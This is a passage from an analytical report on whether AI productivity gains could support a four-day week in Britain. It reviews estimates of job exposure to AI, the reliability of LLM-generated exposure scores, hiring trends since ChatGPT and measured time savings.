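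The American economist Dean Baker replied to this second fear in October 2026, after Bill Gates had predicted that AI would take people's jobs. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, Baker (2026) points out that working hours already differ widely between rich countries, partly because of laws on paid leave and overtime. People work an average of 1,800 hours a year in the United States, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany. Baker argues that even a huge rise in productivity need not cause mass unemployment if governments let the working year shrink.

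Baker's example contains an error. He imagines 150 million Americans who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total, and a productivity gain of one third. He concludes that 180 billion hours would then produce the same output, so everyone could work 1,200 hours a year. But a gain of one third would reduce the total only to 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 each. Baker subtracted a third from the hours, which would require a gain of 50%. The correct result is still a cut of a quarter, to about the German level, so his argument still holds.

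British history also supports the view that hours can change. Average weekly hours fell from around 60 in the late 19th century to 45 a century ago and about 32 today, according to openDemocracy's *As the weekend turns 100, we need to rethink work itself* (2026). Today's average presumably includes many part-timers. But Dowd told the Commons, citing Barclays research, that British hours had dropped by only 5% in forty years, compared with 10% in France, Italy and Spain.

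Baker and Schawbel disagree less than their titles suggest. Baker blames "powerful business interests" for blocking shorter hours in the United States, and neither expects employers to shorten hours voluntarily. Frey, the Oxford academic, told Prakash that the outcome was "a question of choice", which could depend on institutions as well as personal preferences. The evidence fits that view better than any claim that technology alone determines the outcome.

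Bargaining is harder because the time savings measured so far are small. HRreview's *Four‑day work week?* cites research by the St Louis Federal Reserve, in which users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. In a British civil service experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, staff saved 26 minutes a day. Both studies involved older tools, so current savings may be larger. But 26 minutes a day comes to little more than two hours a week, and a day off requires seven or eight. A manager can also fill 26 minutes with extra work without discussing it with a union. To gain a day off, civil servants would have to find the other five or six hours through reorganisation or better software, or persuade the government to accept less output.

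## New British data on AI exposure, 2025 and 2026

Autonomy's 2023 estimates probably relied on American descriptions of jobs and on exposure scores that predate ChatGPT. Its Data Unit, which began with the Covid index, has since worked on two datasets about British jobs. The AI Exposure Index measures exposure from job adverts, and ASPECTT breaks occupations down into tasks and skills. Autonomy has described both datasets but seems to have released neither, so the published evidence on exposed British jobs comes from other researchers.

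### Autonomy's two datasets

Autonomy built the AI Exposure Index, dated 2025, with the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. They used LLMs on the Isambard supercomputer to tag 30 million job adverts. The Autonomy Data Unit's project list gives little more detail, and in June 2026 it still marked the index "No public URL". No report or dataset appears to have followed. The computer is presumably Isambard-AI, a £225 million national facility that supported around 1,000 research projects in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

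Autonomy hasn't disclosed where the adverts came from, which years they cover, which LLM tagged them or what the tags record. A tag could be a score for each task, a label for the whole job or a list of the software it requires, and each would produce a different index. The unit generally uses LLMs "with human verification" for large document collections, but it hasn't published any findings from these adverts or said how often its staff agreed with the tags.

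In a published example of the method, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to estimate the AI exposure of tasks within UK Civil Service roles, from adverts for 193,497 vacancies over six years. Autonomy's collection is about 155 times as large and covers many more kinds of employer, so it would be harder to check.

The ASPECTT database records the skills, tasks, qualifications and technologies for each occupation. According to the Autonomy Institute, a union could use it to see which of its members' tasks could be automated, and a council could use it to look for jobs that workers in a carbon-intensive industry could move into. Autonomy doesn't explain how it built or checked the database, and there seems to be no public download, but it offers to tailor the data to researchers' questions as a project partner.

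Autonomy calls ASPECTT "unprecedented" in the UK. That may have been true at first, but the government now has a library of 22,583 tasks, linked to occupations and skills. Its *Summary of methodology* explains that the team used software to group similar tasks, inspected the groups by hand and compared the tasks with official job descriptions and around 8 million UK vacancies. Outsiders would need similar information about ASPECTT's methods to judge it.

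### What job adverts add

Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) point out in *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus* that O*NET, the American database behind many exposure scores, relies on small surveys and is updated infrequently. They instead extracted tasks, technologies, wages and skills from more than 155 million American job adverts. Analysts can use British adverts to see what British employers ask for without first matching each job to an American one.

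Adverts can also show differences within an occupation. A junior accountant who processes invoices and a senior one who advises clients may have the same occupation code, but their adverts list different tasks. In *London’s workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, a working paper for the Greater London Authority, Dwan-O'Reilly (2026) notes that occupation-level scores miss factors such as seniority and specialisation.

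Job adverts are dated, so researchers can also use them to track how tasks change. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, found little change in the mix of tasks within occupations, using surveys that asked British workers how important 44 activities were in their jobs. The average exposure of jobs rose between 2017 and 2023/24, but 99.6% of the rise came from the growth of more exposed occupations. However, activities as broad as "teamworking" could hide finer changes that adverts might reveal.

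Adverts don't cover jobs that employers fill through internal promotion or personal contacts. They also describe the work of new hires, not of existing staff, whose tasks may have changed since they joined. Some adverts are so vague, such as "a varied role in a busy team", that an LLM has to infer the tasks from the job title, so the result is again an occupation-level score.

A change in hiring can also look like a change in the tasks people do. Suppose employers post 100 adverts for clerks, with an exposure score of 80, and 100 for cooks, with a score of 30. The average score is 55. If adverts for clerks halve the next year, the average falls to 47, though nobody's tasks have changed and no clerk has lost a job. An analyst can avoid this by weighting the adverts by the number of people employed in each occupation.

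### How far to trust scores from an LLM

Research by Henseke and colleagues is the best published guide to how well LLMs rate British jobs. Their Generative AI Susceptibility Index measures the share of a job's activities in which an LLM, or software built on one, could cut the time needed by at least 25% compared with existing tools. LLMs rated 44 activities separately for 25 groups of occupations, producing 1,100 sets of ratings. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important each worker said the activities were, so two people in the same occupation can have different scores. The 44 activities account for only about a third of working hours.

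In August 2025 Henseke and colleagues reported that 13% of UK jobs were highly exposed, meaning that more than half of their activities passed the 25% test. In a later revision they compared ratings from nine LLMs. The task rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of highly exposed jobs ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The researchers therefore now use only each job's position in the ranking.

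The threshold has a similar effect. Raising it from 25% to 50% of the time, with the rest of the instructions unchanged, reduced the share of highly exposed jobs from 29% to 4% but left the ranking nearly the same.

Similar rankings could also reflect a shared bias, since the models' training data probably include the same articles about which jobs AI threatens. Averaging over more models wouldn't remove that bias. The scores do predict who uses AI, which is somewhat reassuring. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, the estimated share of workers using it rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024, while in the least exposed fifth it stayed below 10%. But workers reported their own use, and the same articles may have influenced what they counted as AI.

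If Autonomy publishes a percentage of exposed jobs, it will also need to state the model and threshold it used. With thirty million adverts, random sampling error is very small, but another LLM might have tagged the same adverts differently. Autonomy could test this by running several models on a few thousand of them.

### Why the headline percentages differ

Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan, now one of the Data Unit's six members, co-wrote an earlier study of 22,000 tasks for the think tank IPPR. The study, announced in IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), counted a task as exposed if a person could do it 50% more quickly with AI. With the AI of the time, such as GPT-4, 11% of tasks were exposed. The share would rise to 59% if companies connected AI to their databases and other software, allowing it to place orders, for example.

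The "8 million" in the headline comes from IPPR's worst case, in which employers replace people in every job at risk and 7.9 million jobs are lost. If AI augmented all of those jobs instead, nobody would lose work and the economy would be 13% larger. Autonomy's 2023 estimate of 8.8 million is close to IPPR's worst case, but it is the number of workers who could have a four-day week, not the number of jobs lost.

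Dwan-O'Reilly estimates that 46% of London workers, or almost 2.4 million people, are in exposed occupations, compared with 38% of workers in the UK. The estimate is based on International Labour Organization (ILO) scores for how well AI models of early 2025 could automate each task, and it includes occupations in which only some tasks are exposed. Only 6% of London workers are in the highest group, where AI could automate most tasks, and almost 90% of these workers are in administrative jobs.

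The government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cites a much higher IMF figure of around 70%, based on a broader definition.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues (Autonomy) | Workers who could have a four-day week by 2033 through a 20% productivity gain from AI | 28% in Great Britain, 33% in London |
| Henseke and colleagues | Jobs in which an LLM could cut the time for more than half the activities by at least 25% | Under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the LLM |
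| IPPR | Tasks a person could do 50% more quickly with AI | 11%, or 59% with deeper integration |
| Dwan-O'Reilly | Workers in occupations with at least some tasks that AI could automate | 46% in London, 38% in the UK |
| IMF | Workers in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance | About 70% in the UK |

Only Autonomy's percentage is a forecast of productivity, and the others can't be turned into four-day weeks without further assumptions. Suppose all of a job's activities take equally long, and an LLM cuts the time for exactly half of them by 25%. The worker saves 12.5% of the week, or five hours out of 40, which is three hours short of a day off. So even a job that Henseke and colleagues class as highly exposed may not support a four-day week. The savings on those activities could exceed 25%, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

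IPPR's two figures imply time savings below and above the eight hours needed. If "50% more quickly" means in half the time, and all tasks take equally long, AI would save the average worker about two hours a week with 11% of tasks exposed and almost twelve with 59%. The saving depends mostly on how thoroughly employers connect AI to their other systems.

The estimates agree better on geography. Dwan-O'Reilly's share for London is 21% higher than the UK share, and Autonomy's is 18% higher than its share for Great Britain. Dwan-O'Reilly counts people by where they work, and the figures imply about 5.2 million workers in London. Autonomy's figures imply about 4.5 million, which fits the earlier evidence that it counted people by where they live.

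The measures can give opposite results for the same occupation. Primary school teachers were among the likely winners in Autonomy's 2023 results, but Dwan-O'Reilly puts them in the least exposed group, with carpenters and care workers. The likely reason is the type of score. Autonomy probably used scores based on human abilities, such as understanding speech and writing, which teachers need all day, while the ILO's scores are based on tasks, many of which require a teacher to be in the room.

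### Jobs and hiring since ChatGPT

Employment in exposed occupations has grown so far. Serôdio analysed the ONS's Annual Population Survey up to March 2026 in *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, published by the think tank British Progress in August 2026. After ChatGPT's launch, occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure grew between 1.7% and 6.1% faster than those at the 10th. Employment in the least exposed occupations was 2% to 4% below its 2021 level. Almost all of that fall was in physical work such as building, warehousing and delivery, and Serôdio blames planning restrictions and high costs more than AI. The exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT, so the figures don't show that AI created jobs.

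Job adverts, by contrast, have fallen most in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the column?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Schlicht (2026) divided occupations into three groups by exposure. Online adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed group, 10% in the middle group and 6% in the least exposed. They fell by 23% in customer service and 22% in administration. The pattern disappears in industry totals because industries combine occupations with different levels of exposure. Professional services firms, for instance, employ both accountants and building services staff.

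Job adverts can fall while employment grows, as long as fewer people leave. If a firm of 100 people hires 20 and loses 18 in one year, then hires 15 and loses 11 the next, its hiring falls by a quarter but it grows by four people instead of two. Something similar may be happening among programmers. Serôdio found 18,000 more full-time programmers in the latest year, while LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* shows entry-level hiring of software engineers down by 27%. The occupation may be growing while becoming harder for newcomers to enter. Across all occupations, though, entry-level hiring fell about as fast as total hiring, which was down 14% in the year to April 2026.

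It is much less certain that AI caused the fall in adverts. Henseke and colleagues first compared ONS advert counts for more and less exposed occupations within the same broad group and region. Being three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, rather than a quarter, was associated with about 13% fewer new adverts after 2022. But most exposed jobs can also be done from home, and the correlation between exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.82. When the researchers accounted for remote work, the fall disappeared. They then found a significant rise in adverts for exposed jobs using ratings from seven of the nine LLMs, and no clear change using ratings from the other two.

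In August 2025 they wrote that displacement "may already outweigh productivity gains". In their revised analysis, they don't attribute the fall in adverts to AI, or the narrowing pay gap between more and less exposed occupations, which began to close before ChatGPT was released. Schlicht also thinks it is too early to blame AI with confidence, because firms had hired too many people after the pandemic and then faced higher labour costs.

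Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). This isn't an estimate for the UK, and falls were larger in countries where the law protects employees more strongly.

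Klein Teeselink and Carey also found that two equally exposed jobs can fare differently, depending on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does a human resources specialist's paperwork, the difficult cases that remain require more expertise, and pay tends to rise. If it does the specialised part of a job, as it can for junior software engineers, pay tends to fall.

### Measured time savings

The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot experiment in which researchers recruited 500 people online and randomly gave some of them access to an LLM. The participants worked on four tasks that represented activities common to many occupations. On average, those with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute than those without it, but the difference in the time they took was not statistically significant.

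They may still have saved time. If people score 1.25 times as many points and 1.61 times as many per minute, they take about 1.25 ÷ 1.61 = 78% of the time, a saving of 22%. The pilot was too small to distinguish this from no saving. If the saving were real and applied to a whole job, it would be enough for a four-day week, but four short tasks can't establish that.

The results also varied by task. When participants interpreted information for other people, AI cut the time by 42% without a significant change in quality. In monitoring and technical specification, it raised quality by 22% and 23% but saved no measurable time. In planning, it made no significant difference to time or quality. Employers may value the quality gains as much as the time savings, but only the time savings can give employees time off.

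The pilot used a model from early 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. The AI Security Institute plans to add more work activities and to test how well AI agents can do them with minimal human help.
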